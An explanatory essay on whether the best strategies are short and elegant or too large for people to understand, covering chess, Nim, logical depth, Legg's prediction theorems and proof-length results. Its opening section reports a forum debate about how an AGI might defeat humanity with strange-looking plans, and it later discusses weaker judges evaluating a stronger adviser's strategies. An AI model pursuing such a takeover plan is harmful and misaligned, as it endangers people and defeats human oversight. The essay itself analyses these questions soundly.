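# Whether the best strategies are simple and elegant or too large for human minds to understand

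## The question and the dispute that raised it

A strategy is a rule that says what to do in every situation. A chess strategy gives a move for every position a player could meet, which is far more positions than anybody has written down. A plan is the part of a strategy meant for one situation, such as a way to win from the current position.

People have mostly found their strategies by reasoning in terms they could teach one another, such as "castle early" or "keep the supply lines short". Computers now find strategies too, and in chess and Go theirs beat those of the best human players. As problem-solvers improve, they might converge on short ideas that people can learn and follow, or their strategies might grow into large amounts of interconnected detail, with no parts small enough for a person to think about separately. The difference matters to anyone who has to approve a strategy they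 could not have found.

### The 2023 thread

Both views appear in an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Christopher King's post *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* (12 May 2023) asked what it would look like if an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as people across most mental work) set out to defeat humanity. King used chess to cast doubt on the usual guess, which involves exotic technology such as nanorobots. He wrote that chess computers valued the pieces roughly as people already did by the 18th century, found no new openings, and played ugly moves, but still won. He quoted Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, on how computers will play any move, however absurd it looks.

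On King's account, superhuman play is usually understandable but looks dumb. In his deliberately silly example, you get a phone call about free mayonnaise, and the next day you are in a cult, breaking into an armory in Mexico. The steps are easy to follow, but nobody could have picked that plan in advance from the enormous number of plans that look equally stupid.

King had a second argument that doesn't depend on chess. If a sensible-looking route to world domination existed, some human group would already be pursuing it, so any remaining route probably looks foolish. The argument has a gap, because a plan can look sensible and still go untried if nobody has the skill to carry it out.

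A commenter, p.b., disputed the chess example, arguing that old engines played ugly moves because of their limitations and won because no human could out-calculate them. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays beautiful games, and ordinary modern engines no longer make moves that look dumb. p.b. concluded that "in the limit superior play will tend to be beautiful and elegant". p.b. thought that if early computer chess had any lesson for an AGI takeover, it was that unremarkable strategies can succeed through vastly superhuman execution.

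In that quotation, one strategy is superior to another if it gets better results at a stated aim. Deep Blue's play was superior to Kasparov's over their 1997 match, though still far from the best possible. "In the limit" means as the skill or computing power of the strategy's maker grows without bound, which in a finite game like chess leads to perfect play. AlphaZero's games are therefore evidence about play short of that limit, and p.b. extrapolated from them.

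Another commenter, almost certainly Mo Putera, quoted p.b.'s prediction and rejected it, drawing on Thomas Griffiths's *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). The identification rests on a comment under Putera's name elsewhere that summarises the paper in nearly the same words. The paper attributes the human habit of splitting problems into parts to limited time, computation and communication. Putera argued that without these limits, strategies would no longer need to come in parts that fit into human working memory. They would look weird and overwhelming to us, though not necessarily dumb. He thought AlphaZero was the wrong example and preferred the tablebase, a computed table giving the result of perfect play for every position of a chess endgame.

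Griffiths supports this conclusion less strongly than it first appears. If people split problems into parts because they are short of computation, a machine with plenty of computation can do without the parts. But it may still use them, because some problems may divide so naturally that any good solution divides along the same lines. Putera's argument supports "need not be decomposable", but p.b. had made a claim about what tends to happen, and only actual cases can show how often good solutions divide into parts.

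### Working memory and chunks

Working memory holds the few items a person can keep in mind and relate at once. A chunk is a familiar pattern that counts as one item. Most people can't hold twelve random letters in working memory, but they can hold a familiar twelve-letter word because it is a single chunk.

A draft forum essay on how research fields make progress, *Draft/WIP*, puts the default limit of working memory at four to seven chunks. Writing on a whiteboard stretches this somewhat. The essay's main point is that nobody can invent an idea with thirty parts that someone must consider together until they find a way to think of it as having fewer. The same limit affects learning. Matuschak points out in *Complex ideas may be hard to learn in part because their components overflow working memory* that a reader who has just met many new terms will absorb little from a sentence that uses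 many of them at once.

This means that what counts as "too large for a human mind" can change. A strategy that nobody can understand today might become understandable once somebody has coined the right concepts and a generation of students has practised them. Understanding also depends on how the parts fit together, not just on how many there are. A car has thousands of parts, but mechanics cope because it is decomposable, meaning that it divides into parts that a person can understand with little reference to the others. They can think about the brakes without thinking about the gearbox. Putera's prediction would hold permanently only if the strategies stayed too large to understand whatever new chunks people learned.

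### Speedruns, cheetahs and chaotic plans

In another reply to King, one person brought up speedruns, attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible. The fastest ones often look insane to a casual player but work far better than ordinary play. Somebody answered that runs built on glitches usually take a lot of trial and error against a perfect copy of the game, which nobody has for the real world, and that more robust strategies might look more elegant.

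In a related reply, one participant argued that even a very capable planner would avoid chaotic plans. A plan that relies on manipulating a web of people is vulnerable to differences in their personalities and to whatever happens to them, so the planner would look for something more predictable, which would seem less weird to us. Another participant agreed but wondered whether such plans exist, even in theory.

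The robustness argument has some force, since a plan with few dependencies has fewer ways to go wrong. But it establishes less than it seems to, because another way to make a strategy robust is to prepare a separate response to each thing that might go wrong, and each response makes the strategy longer. A robust strategy could easily be a very large collection of simple plans.

Whether a strategy seems elegant also depends on the observer. One commenter suggested that a cheetah would consider a rapid sprint the elegant way to catch prey, and would find human hunters graceless when they throw things or chase an animal until it collapses from the heat. Observers may call a strategy ugly partly because they lack the ability it relies on.

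### Brute facts and missing explanations

The dispute came up again in a later exchange on the same forum. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a running page of brief posts, David Manheim asked whether there are heights of creation that human minds cannot reach, or whether even a superintelligence's work would stay mostly understandable. He cited chess in support of the second possibility, since people can follow AlphaZero's games. He also gave a reason to expect understandable results in some domains, whatever the designer's ability. A city, for example, exists for its residents, so it is a bad city if they cannot find their way around it. This reason applies only where being understood by people is part of the aim. It does not apply to a drug, which can work even if the patient doesn't understand it.

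Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, questioned the word "mostly". In some endgames the computed best play runs to dozens of moves, and he thought any human sense of understanding it was largely illusory. In his view, those moves are "brute facts" determined by the whole game tree, and they have no small, self-contained explanation like the one for a knight fork. Asking why such a move is best would be like asking why the billionth digit of pi is what it is. He added that chess in the real world always runs on some particular software, where the strongest "move" might be to exploit a bug that ends the game at once.

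Manheim replied that exhaustive search differs from intelligence. As far as he understood, computers excel in endgames mainly through memorised tables or longer lookahead rather than better judgement. The distinction matters for designing viruses or nanomachines, where the possibilities multiply far too quickly to check them all. Superhuman achievement in those fields is out of reach if it requires exhaustive search, but if it comes from intuitions like move 37, the move in AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol that startled experts, machines might do things there that people cannot understand.

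An unnamed participant went further and questioned whether the endgames really are inexplicable. Perhaps an elegant explanation exists, the participant suggested, but no AI has yet modelled human readers well enough to write the textbook. The participant also argued that invention cannot work by brute force, because inventing a microscope, for example, takes a good model or rule of thumb at every major step. With enough textbooks, one could explain a nuclear bomb to someone from the 16th century, and perhaps an anti-ageing cure to us. Manheim objected that this assumes the cure can be explained in our terms, when it might instead look like a random set of actions that happen to produce the outcome. Someone else put the burden of proof on those who believe that human minds can reach everything, and asked whether we have passed some threshold that would make this possible.

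Gwern's endgames show that best play can lack any explanation that people currently have. They don't show that no explanation exists, which is hard to establish because somebody could still find one later. Manheim's point about search limits the example further, since nobody can build a tablebase for politics or medicine. But his two options, an exhaustive table or a short idea, leave out many possibilities, including trained neural networks. Gwern mentioned, for example, that networks that classify images rely on patterns people cannot see, and that they perform worse when researchers erase those patterns.

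### Three senses of "simple"

The participants disagreed partly because they measured simplicity in different ways. Suppose a lock has a thousand-digit code that its owner copied from the digits of pi, starting at the billionth place. The strategy for opening the lock is to type in those digits.

The description length of a strategy, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For this lock it is small, because a short program can compute pi and print the right digits. The computation cost is the number of steps needed to compute the next action from that description. Here it is large, because with known methods the program runs for billions of steps before it prints a single digit. Explanation length is the length of the shortest argument that would show a given reader why the strategy works. For a reader who knows what pi is, one sentence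 saying that the owner used pi is enough. But if the same reader asks why the first digit is, say, a 7 and not a 2, nobody knows an answer shorter than the calculation.

Now suppose the owner chose the code by rolling dice. The program almost certainly has to contain the whole code, so the description is much longer. But the program needs almost no computation, because it just reads the digits off.

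Perfect chess resembles the lock set from pi. A program that searches every line of play to the end is short, and so is the argument that it never does worse than the position allows. But the program would take far too long to run, and the reason for a particular move may be as long as the search. So it can be right both to call perfect chess simple because the program fits on a page and to call its moves brute facts, as Gwern does.

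"Elegant" causes similar confusion. In the sense that matters for understanding, a strategy is elegant if it has a short explanation in concepts the reader has or can learn. p.b. may well have meant beauty, the quality that chess players admire in a game. A strategy can have one of these qualities without the other. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, in a passage that Putera quotes elsewhere, complains that an elegant proof is often a clever trick that explains nothing.

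### Following, predicting and judging

Following a strategy means seeing why its actions help, either as they happen or afterwards. People can do this to different degrees. Cheng describes agreeing with every step of a proof while having no idea what is going on, like being led through a dark forest.

Predicting a strategy means naming its next action in advance, which is much harder than understanding an explanation of it. King cites a principle named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, that if we could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do, we would be that smart ourselves. In the example of the nuclear bomb, someone from the 16th century might follow the explanation perfectly well, but their country would still lose a war to an opponent whose weapons it could not have foreseen.

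Judging a strategy means deciding, before anyone carries it out, whether it will work and whether its effects are acceptable. People can fail at this even when they can see every move. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the match against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016) remarked that AlphaGo seemed to play games that looked evenly matched to human players and then win. He added a note that its loss in the fourth game at least partially invalidated the piece. A judge would also get King's mayonnaise plan wrong, understanding it easily but dismissing it as stupid.

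People can sometimes judge part of a strategy without following it. Manheim had imagined a superintelligence composing music that sounds like static to us, and Gwern answered that people could test whether the static has structure by checking whether other algorithms can predict or compress it. Such a test can show that the structure is real, but not that anybody should want what it does. To decide that, the judge (the weaker party, who must evaluate a strategy) will usually need an explanation from the adviser (the stronger party, who proposed it). The defender of explicable technology in Manheim's thread conceded that the AI also has to want to explain itself in simple terms.

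## Proofs about how short an optimal strategy can be

Mathematics partly settles the dispute for finite games of perfect information, because each has at least one perfect strategy whose description is barely longer than the rules. In these games, two players take turns, both see the whole position, chance plays no role, and play always ends. Chess qualifies as long as some rule stops play from going on forever.

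### Searching backwards from the end

The proof is a method for finding the strategy. The rules determine the result of every finished position. One move before the end, the player to move can compare every reachable position and choose the best result, so that position has a value too. Repeating this step gives every position a value, back to the start. Programmers call this minimax because each player picks the move that makes the opponent's best result as bad as possible. A player who always chooses the move with the best value, breaking ties by taking the first in alphabetical order, plays perfectly.

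A program that does this has two parts. One part states the rules: which moves are legal, and who has won when the game stops. The other part is the backward search, which takes a few lines of code and is the same for noughts and crosses as for chess. In terms of description length, written K:

K(strategy) ≤ K(rules) + c

Here c is the length of the search code, which doesn't depend on the game. *Chess and nim*, an essay on a personal website, points out that such a program isn't hard to write and would definitely finish and print whether chess is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Writers often credit the method to the logician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* objects that Zermelo never worked backwards from the end, and attributes the method to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

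The alphabetical tie-break helps keep the strategy short. Many positions offer several equally good moves, and someone who chose among them by rolling dice would still play perfectly, but a full record of those choices would be enormous. So the inequality guarantees that one perfect strategy is short, but a vast number of others can be long. It also uses a narrow definition of "perfect". In a drawn position, minimax treats all drawing moves as equal, even if one sets a trap that most people would fall into. Choosing the trap requires a model of the opponent, which isn't in the rules of chess.

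A bigger limitation is that the inequality guarantees a short strategy only if the rules are short. The rules of chess fit in a leaflet. The "rules" of a war or a disease would have to cover how each person or molecule behaves, and nobody knows how long that description would be. If it ran to a million pages, the inequality would still hold, but the perfect strategy could be a million pages long too.

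### Short descriptions that take very long to run

The chess program would never finish on any computer anyone could build. Charles Bennett, a physicist known for his work on the theory of computation, calls an object logically deep if it has a short description but takes a long computation to produce. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he says the idea came from organised things in nature, which carry internal evidence of a complicated past. He argues that if the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, then the program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

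Bennett defines depth with two numbers so that it doesn't depend on the shortest program alone, since a program a few bits longer might run far faster. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. Any program that fast must therefore contain information that a shorter, slower program could compute.

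By this definition, the lock code copied from pi appears to be deep, since a program that lists the digits needs about 3,300 bits to produce what the slow program calculates. The code made by rolling dice is almost certainly shallow, and so is a code of a thousand zeros, because the short program that produces the zeros is also fast. A complete table of perfect chess moves would be far deeper than the pi code, provided that nobody finds a fast way to produce it. In an earlier chapter, Bennett (1994) distinguishes a system that is capable of complex behaviour from one in which that behaviour has actually occurred. The finished table resembles the second kind of system, whereas the rules of chess resemble the first.

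Depth is a property of the whole table rather than of a single move, because a program that prints "rook to a7" is both short and fast. An adviser could tell you the move in a second, but explaining why it wins is harder.

You can prove that a maze has a way out by showing one route. Aviezri Fraenkel explains in *Combinatorial Games* (1996) that "White can win" is a different kind of claim. It means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on until White wins. The evidence is a branching tree instead of a single path. If Black has thirty possible replies each time, a win in which Black replies four times involves 810,000 lines of play. A player can sometimes deal with most of them at once, for example by noticing that Black's king can't leave the corner. Whether the win has a short explanation depends on whether there are enough observations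 like that one.

### Nim, where one idea replaces the search

In Nim, the players take turns removing objects from piles. On each turn a player picks one pile and takes as many objects from it as they like, and whoever takes the last object of all wins. Suppose that the piles hold 3, 4 and 5. The winning method starts by writing the numbers in binary, as sums of fours, twos and ones:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
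| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row has a 0 under each column with an even number of ones and a 1 under each column with an odd number. Here it is 010, which is 2. The player to move should make the binary sum zero by changing the twos digit of one pile. Cutting the pile of 3 to 1 does this, because it turns 011 into 001. The same change would make the other piles bigger, turning 4 into 6 and 5 into 7, so cutting the 3 to 1 is the only winning move.

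The opponent now faces 1, 4 and 5. Any move changes at least one digit of exactly one pile, so the sum stops being zero. The first player can always make it zero again. They find the leftmost column with an odd number of 1s, choose a pile that has a 1 there, and change that pile's digit in every column with an odd number of 1s. The pile gets smaller because its leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0. For instance, if the opponent cuts the 5 to 2, the piles are 1, 4 and 2 and the sum is 7, so the first player cuts the 4 to 3. An empty table has a sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last object.

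That explanation is complete, and a child who has learned binary can follow it. It works just as well for piles of a million, where the tree of possible games is far larger than the tree for chess. Fraenkel (2006) used this fact to argue against the usual account that chess is hard because it has an enormous number of possible moves, since even a moderately sized Nim game has more possible moves than chess and is still easy.

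A strategy can still be practical in a very long game if each move is quick to work out. In an essay on the path from Nim to chess, Fraenkel joked that people dislike computing for an exponential length of time but enjoy watching others, such as chess players, suffer for that long. His approach, which he summarised in *Can one perceive the alpine wind of a game?*, was to add complications to Nim one at a time and see where the difficulty arises. Some complications add little difficulty. If nobody may take more than three objects in a turn, the only change to the method is to divide each pile by four first and use the remainder. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 become 3, 0 and 1, the binary sum is still 2, and reducing the pile of 3 to 1 still wins.

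### Chess on larger boards

Other complications rule out any fast method. Computer scientists usually measure difficulty by how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger, so to study chess this way they need bigger versions of it. In generalised chess the board has n rows and n columns, each side still has one king, and the number of other pieces grows with the board. In 1981 Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that telling whether White can force a win from a given position in this game is Exptime-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time, where a small increase in a problem's size multiplies the work. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so generalised chess does too. Unlike many results about difficulty, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

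The theorem is about telling who wins, but there is probably no quick rule that picks perfect moves without telling who wins, either. If there were, a computer could find the winner by using the rule to play both sides, and it would need only a modest amount of memory. Most complexity theorists think that so little memory isn't enough for every Exptime problem, though nobody has proved it.

These theorems concern growth as the board gets larger, so they prove nothing about the ordinary 8×8 board. Hans Bodlaender remarked in a newsgroup argument that a program can solve ordinary chess in constant time (Juola and Bodlaender, 1997). He meant that the number of positions is fixed, so the work has a fixed limit, though that limit may be absurdly large.

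Fraenkel thought it "rather unlikely" that chess has an easy strategy that everyone has missed, mainly because of the theorem about large boards. This is a fairly good argument from plausibility. An easy rule for the 8×8 board would have to depend on something that stops working on larger boards, and nobody has suggested what that might be. But proofs like this theorem's rely on positions constructed to imitate other hard problems, with far more pieces than a real game has. An ordinary board may be too small to contain them.

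### Legg's theorems on prediction

Strategists usually have to work out how the world behaves from what has happened so far, unlike chess players, who know the rules in advance. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg asked whether a short program could be good in general at the simplest version of this task.

In Legg's setting, the world is an endless sequence of 0s and 1s generated by some program, and the sequence's complexity is its description length. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Legg set no limits on the predictors' time, memory or data.

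A very simple predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than it is. For example, a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn it (Lemma 3.2).

But every predictor also has an infinite sequence that defeats it (Lemma 3.3). Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits. If the predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, the sequence runs 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and every guess is wrong. A program that generates such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most a little more complex than the predictor. A predictor that guesses at random still can't do much better than a coin flip, because the program can estimate which digit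 the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one.

In his main theorem (4.3), Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, give or take a constant. The predictor never learns the sequence built to contradict it, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. But the sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity can fall below n by no more than that constant. For example, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself be at least about a million bits long.

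A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits need not be much longer than n bits itself (Lemma 4.2). Legg's predictor runs all these programs side by side. Some of them get stuck forever, and there is no general way to tell a stuck program from a slow one, so the predictor also stores the number of programs that produce endless sequences. At each step, it waits until that many programs have produced enough digits, then copies the first one that agrees with the digits seen so far. Eventually, the only programs that still agree are ones that generate the sequence, and every prediction from then on is correct. Storing the number takes about n bits, plus an amount that grows only with the logarithm of n, so the shortest predictor for the whole class has a complexity of roughly n.

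Legg concluded that no theory of prediction that a computer could use is both elegant, by which he meant short, and highly general. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every possible program, is elegant and general, but no computer can carry it out. Legg extended his conclusion to machines that learn to act for rewards, since they have to predict which actions will lead to rewards.

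Another of Legg's results greatly weakens the support this gives Putera, who expected the best strategies to be overwhelming. One fixed, short predictor will learn every sequence whose first n digits can be generated in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough (Lemma 6.2). It tries all programs of length up to n for a limited number of steps and copies the first that matches the sequence so far. By the hundredth digit this takes up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, so nobody will ever run the predictor, even though it is short. Legg noted that a limit that grows much faster than 2ⁿ would work just as well. The sequences that require long predictors are therefore, in his words, "practically impossible to compute", and it is hard to see how anything in nature could generate them.

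The theorem is more limiting when the predictor and the world have similar computing power. Legg pointed out that the same argument works for measures of complexity that include running time, because reversing a digit takes almost no computation. An opponent who has your program and slightly more computing time can contradict every guess you make. A strategist therefore has more reason to worry about rivals of similar strength who can read the strategist's plans than about weather or disease.

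Legg also proved that any consistent system of axioms that can express the relevant claims has a complexity limit (Theorem 7.1). Above that limit, no proof in the system can establish that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity, even when it does. He estimated the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system, which is not a large program. But the predictors this affects are again for sequences that no physical process is likely to produce.

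### One game or every environment

Minimax and Legg's theorem seem at first to conflict. Minimax gives a perfect strategy that is hardly longer than the problem's description, while Legg's theorem shows that a very long strategy is needed for a problem that can be stated in one sentence: "Predict every sequence of complexity up to a million bits."

A single fixed game differs from Legg's class of sequences in whether a computer can turn the description into a solution. The game's rules contain everything that perfect play requires, and backward search is certain to find it, given enough time. The description of Legg's class leaves out which programs get stuck. That information is fully determined, but no short program can compute it, so it has to be in the predictor from the start. A chess player who switched to a new game would need only the new rules, but a predictor for every environment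 up to a given complexity has to be able to handle all of them without information about which one it faces.

Minimax also solves an easier problem, since it guarantees a result against every possible reply and so doesn't need to predict which one the opponent will choose. Legg's predictor succeeds only if its predictions eventually become correct, and the sequence that defeats it is constructed so that each term differs from the one predicted.

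The limit that p.b. and Putera argued about depends on what is growing. If the strategy-maker gets more and more computing power for one game with short rules, a short perfect strategy exists all along. But if the range of possible environments grows, and some of them take an enormous amount of computation, the strategy has to grow too. Both results are about description length. Explanation length behaves differently, and the best evidence for that comes from logic.

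### Proofs too long to write down

Logicians measure the length of an explanation by counting the symbols in a formal proof, and the count depends on the language the proof is written in. First-order logic can make claims about all objects of some kind, such as all numbers. Second-order logic can also make claims about all collections of those objects, third-order logic about collections of collections, and so on.

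Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving up one level of logic can shorten proofs by almost any amount. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) restates the result for arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof at the lower level is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the theorem's shortest proof at the higher level. If the higher-level proof takes 100 symbols, for example, the lower-level one might take more than 2^100, or far more.

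The philosopher George Boolos found a vivid example, which he published in 1987 as "A Curious Inference". It involves a function f of two positive whole numbers, with three rules:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The first row doubles x, and each later row applies the row before it repeatedly. In the second row, f(2, x) is 2 to the power of x. In the third, f(3, 4) is 65,536. In the fourth, f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below it, which is too large to write in ordinary digits.

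Boolos then supposed that the number 1 has some property D, and that whenever a number has D, the next number does too. He concluded that f(5, 5) has D. Anybody can see that this follows, just as domino number f(5, 5) will fall if the first domino falls and each domino knocks over the next.

First-order logic can also prove it, but roughly speaking the proof has to work through the cases one at a time. Ketland, in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes Boolos's calculation that any proof in the system of a standard logic textbook has at least f(4, 4) symbols. Boolos described writing out such a proof as "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility".

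The proof takes about a page in second-order logic. Its central idea is the inductive collection, which contains 1 and, for every number it contains, the next number too. Let N be the collection of everything that belongs to all inductive collections. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The next step is to show that f never leads out of N. In the first row, each value is two more than the previous one, so all the values stay in N. Now suppose that applying one row to anything in N gives a value in N. The next row starts with 2, which is in N, and each later value comes from applying the previous row to a value already in N. So all the values in that row are in N too, and the same holds for every row after it. It follows that f(5, 5) is in N. The things with property D also form an inductive collection, so everything in N has D, including f(5, 5). The proof doesn't require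 anyone to calculate f(5, 5). Ketland divided the argument into fourteen small steps, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified each of them quickly.

Boolos concluded from this that people's thinking cannot resemble a proof in a standard first-order system, since they recognise at once that the inference is valid. According to *Explosion and Cut Required* (Heck 2022), Boolos went further and argued that a proper formal version of ordinary mathematical reasoning has to be second-order.

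Lemmas, which are intermediate results proved once and then reused, can similarly shorten proofs within a single logic. Any first-order proof can be rewritten without lemmas, but Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, showed that the rewritten proof may be longer by a stack of exponentials. The stack's height is almost the nesting depth of the most deeply nested statement in the original proof. However, lemmas don't always keep first-order proofs short. A contributor to the mailing list thread *Induction illogical?* described a family of results that have short proofs by induction, but whose first-order proofs, even with lemmas, become astronomically long after only a few members of the family.

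This also happens with everyday facts. Ketland gives the example that if 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two of them must share a house. If you may talk about numbers and sets, the proof takes a few lines, using the principle that when there are more things than boxes, some box must hold at least two things. If you may talk only about people and houses, he estimates that the shortest first-order proof probably has more than 100 million symbols. Non-mathematicians found the same kind of reasoning obvious when he told them that there were 20 people and only 15 handouts, so some would have to share.

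In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to several programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic, which covers all the levels at once. None could solve it without help, because provers of the time couldn't invent the definitions they needed. The researchers then added two definitions, one for "inductive collection" and one for "f(x, y) belongs to the smallest inductive collection". With these, various provers found a short proof and, to the researchers' surprise, discovered the necessary lemmas by themselves. A companion piece, *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, needed only one or two definitions.

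This is the formal counterpart of coining a new chunk. The facts and the conclusion stay the same, but an explanation that wouldn't fit in the universe now fits on a page. The length of an explanation therefore depends on which concepts the reader has. It also depends on which ones they accept, because richer logics assume more. Ketland applies this to nominalists, philosophers who deny that numbers and sets exist. They agree that two of the 100 people must share a house, but he argues that they can't give an acceptable reason to believe it, since the short proof mentions things they reject and the long one is too long to check. A judge who refuses an adviser's concepts could end up in the same position.

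### How far this reaches into ordinary problems

All these theorems are about worst cases. Generalised chess has some positions that no fast method can handle, but a fast method might still be right about nearly all the positions that players reach. A post in *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, took the theorem as evidence that chess will always have "a large, hard core of tactics", but expected principles and rules of thumb to capture much of the rest. The theorem doesn't establish how large the core is on a real board.

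The results about games and sequences also apply only to exactly optimal strategies, and a player who accepts a near-optimal result may need a much shorter one. They do not rule out that a judge could check a claim about a position without reading the whole game tree, for instance by listening to two advisers argue over the claim.

It is difficult to prove that something has no short explanation, as with Gwern's endgames, or no short description. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any given system of axioms has a limit, and that the system can't be used to prove that a particular object's shortest description is longer than that limit. Legg modelled his last theorem on Chaitin's proof. Boolos did prove that no short proof exists in first-order logic, but he gave a short one himself in a richer logic. If Gwern is right that some endgame moves are brute facts, the most anyone could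 prove is that they have no short explanation in some stated set of concepts.

But there may not always be a right concept to find. In any consistent axiom system rich enough for arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. If there were a computable limit on how long the proofs could get, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by trying all proofs up to that limit, and logicians have shown that no computer can do this. Richer systems shorten some of these proofs, but they also have short theorems with very long proofs. Adding a theorem to the axioms gives it a one-line proof, but that proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

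## When a simple strategy is nearly as good as the best one

A near-optimal strategy comes within a stated small amount of the best possible result. Game theory has a general theorem about how simple such a strategy can be.

### A short list instead of a huge mixture

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock will lose to anyone who notices, so the best strategy is to pick at random with equal chances. "Always rock" is a pure strategy, which has no randomness. A mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies at random. John von Neumann proved that in any finite zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result against every opponent. That result is the value of the game, and no strategy can guarantee more.

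In a large game, the optimal mixture may combine so many pure strategies, each with its own probability, that nobody could write it down. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved in 1994 that a short list does nearly as well. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the opponent has n pure strategies. Choose any small shortfall ε, and any whole number k with

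k ≥ ln(n) / (2ε²)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Then there is a list of k pure strategies, possibly with repeats, such that a player who picks from it with equal chances will average within ε of the game's value, whatever the opponent does.

The proof starts with a list of k pure strategies drawn at random from the optimal mixture. Against any one reply by the opponent, the list's average payoff is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, and its expected value is at least the value of the game. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound in probability theory, the chance that this average falls short of the game's value by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). The opponent has n possible replies, so the expected number that cause such a shortfall is at most n × e^(−2kε²), which is less than 1 once k exceeds ln(n)/(2ε²). Since the number of such replies is always a whole number,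 some lists must have none.

If the opponent has a million pure strategies and the player accepts a shortfall of 0.05, then ln(1,000,000) is about 13.82, and dividing by 0.005 gives 2,763.1, so a list of 2,764 strategies is enough. If the opponent had a billion strategies, the list would only grow to 4,145. Reducing the shortfall lengthens the list much more. With a million opponent strategies, cutting the shortfall to 0.01 takes a list of 69,078.

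However, the theorem limits only how many pure strategies the player needs, not how large each one is. In chess, for example, one perfect strategy is enough, but it has to supply a move for every position. In Lipton and Young's applications, the pure strategies are circuits or computer programs. If each program had a million lines, a list of 2,764 programs would have nearly three billion lines.

The number n can also be far larger than it looks. An opponent who faces 100 separate yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies, and the formula then gives a list of 13,863 strategies for a shortfall of 0.05. The list grows in proportion to the number of situations the opponent might face, which is enormous in most real conflicts. The theorem removes the need for an elaborate mixture but doesn't make the individual strategies in it any simpler.

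### Why noise favours simple rules

Statistics offers a different reason to expect simple strategies to do well. Suppose a doctor has records of 200 patients and wants to predict who will relapse. A rule based on two yes-or-no questions sorts them into four groups of about 50, which is enough for chance differences between patients to roughly average out. A rule based on ten questions creates 1,024 groups, most of them empty or with a single patient. Its prediction for a new patient may repeat what happened to the one similar patient in the records.

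Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. Bias is the error a rule makes because it is too crude to fit the real pattern, and variance is the error that comes from fitting chance patterns in a particular sample. Complicated rules have less bias but more variance, and noise increases the variance.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, used this to explain why simple models often match complicated ones on data about medicine, lending and criminal justice. They studied the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best model's, for example within one percentage point.

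Their argument has four steps. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. Models therefore do worse on new data than on the data used to fit them. Analysts notice this when they test on data they had set aside, so they switch to a simpler class of models. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best, so an even simpler model is more likely to be among those nearly as good. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) fell as the noise rose. They checked the fourth step on 19 datasets.

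Noise makes models harder to tell apart. If a fraction ρ of the outcomes flip at random, a model that was wrong with probability L becomes wrong with probability ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L. With 20 per cent of outcomes flipped, two models that were wrong 10 and 12 per cent of the time become wrong 26 and 27.2 per cent of the time. On 1,000 test cases, chance typically moves an error rate of that size by about 1.4 points, more than the 1.2-point gap between the two models.

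But with enough data, an analyst could still tell which model is better. This part of the case for simplicity weakens as the strategy-maker gains data, and a program that can simulate its problem can generate as much data as its computing power allows. However much data there is, though, noise still shrinks the better model's advantage, here from 2 points to 1.2.

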